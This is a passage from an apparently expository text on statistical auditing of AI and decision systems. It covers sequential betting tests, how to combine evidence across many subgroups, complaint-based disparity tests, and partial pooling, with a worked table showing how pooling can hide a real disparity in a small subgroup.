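Betting also lets the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* to search for subgroups on which a model performs badly, sometimes reaching a conclusion after about 20 observations. Their method can also pass a system, but a pass means little if the search was weak. In their simulations, audits with less effective search strategies often passed models that had a real weakness.

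*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine separate bets when an audit covers many groups. A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups requires the wealth for at least one group to reach 400. Multiplying the groups' wealths is faster when most groups have a disparity, but very slow when only one does. Averaging them works better in that case. Splitting the initial wealth equally between multiplying and averaging does nearly as well as the better of the two.

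An auditor who has no record of decisions can still run a sequential test on complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group files more than its share of reports of harm. Suppose the group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. If its members report at most 25% more readily than average for the same amount of harm, their true rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. The auditor cannot confirm that 25% limit from the reports alone.

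### Partial pooling across subgroups

When subgroups are small, an auditor can also use data from the other subgroups to help estimate each one's rate. Wang describes mixed-effects models, which treat the differences between units as draws from a shared distribution. Applied to subgroups, such a model pulls each estimated rate towards the average, and pulls the rates of small subgroups furthest. This is called partial pooling. The empirical Bayes methods for exam questions described earlier work similarly.

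In a simple version, the weight on a subgroup's own data is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the typical spread of true rates between subgroups, σ² is the variance of a single decision and n is the subgroup's size. The rest of the weight goes to the overall average. Suppose τ is 5 points, the overall approval rate is 50%, and a subgroup has an observed rate of 30%.

| People in the subgroup | Weight on its own data | Disparity after pooling |
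|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 3 points |
| 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| 500 | 83% | 17 points |

If subgroups really differ by only about 5 points, pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, because a 20-point gap among 20 people is probably mostly noise. But pooling relies on the assumption that no subgroup is very unusual, and a small subgroup has too little data to show that the assumption is wrong. If the program really approves only 30% of this subgroup, pooling hides most of the disparity.

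The pooled interval can be misleading too. For the subgroup of 20, it runs from a 12-point disadvantage to a 6-point advantage, which excludes the true 20-point disadvantage. The subgroup's own data give an interval from a 42-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage, which is wider but includes the true value. An auditor who pools should therefore also publish each subgroup's size, its own rate and the interval from its own data.
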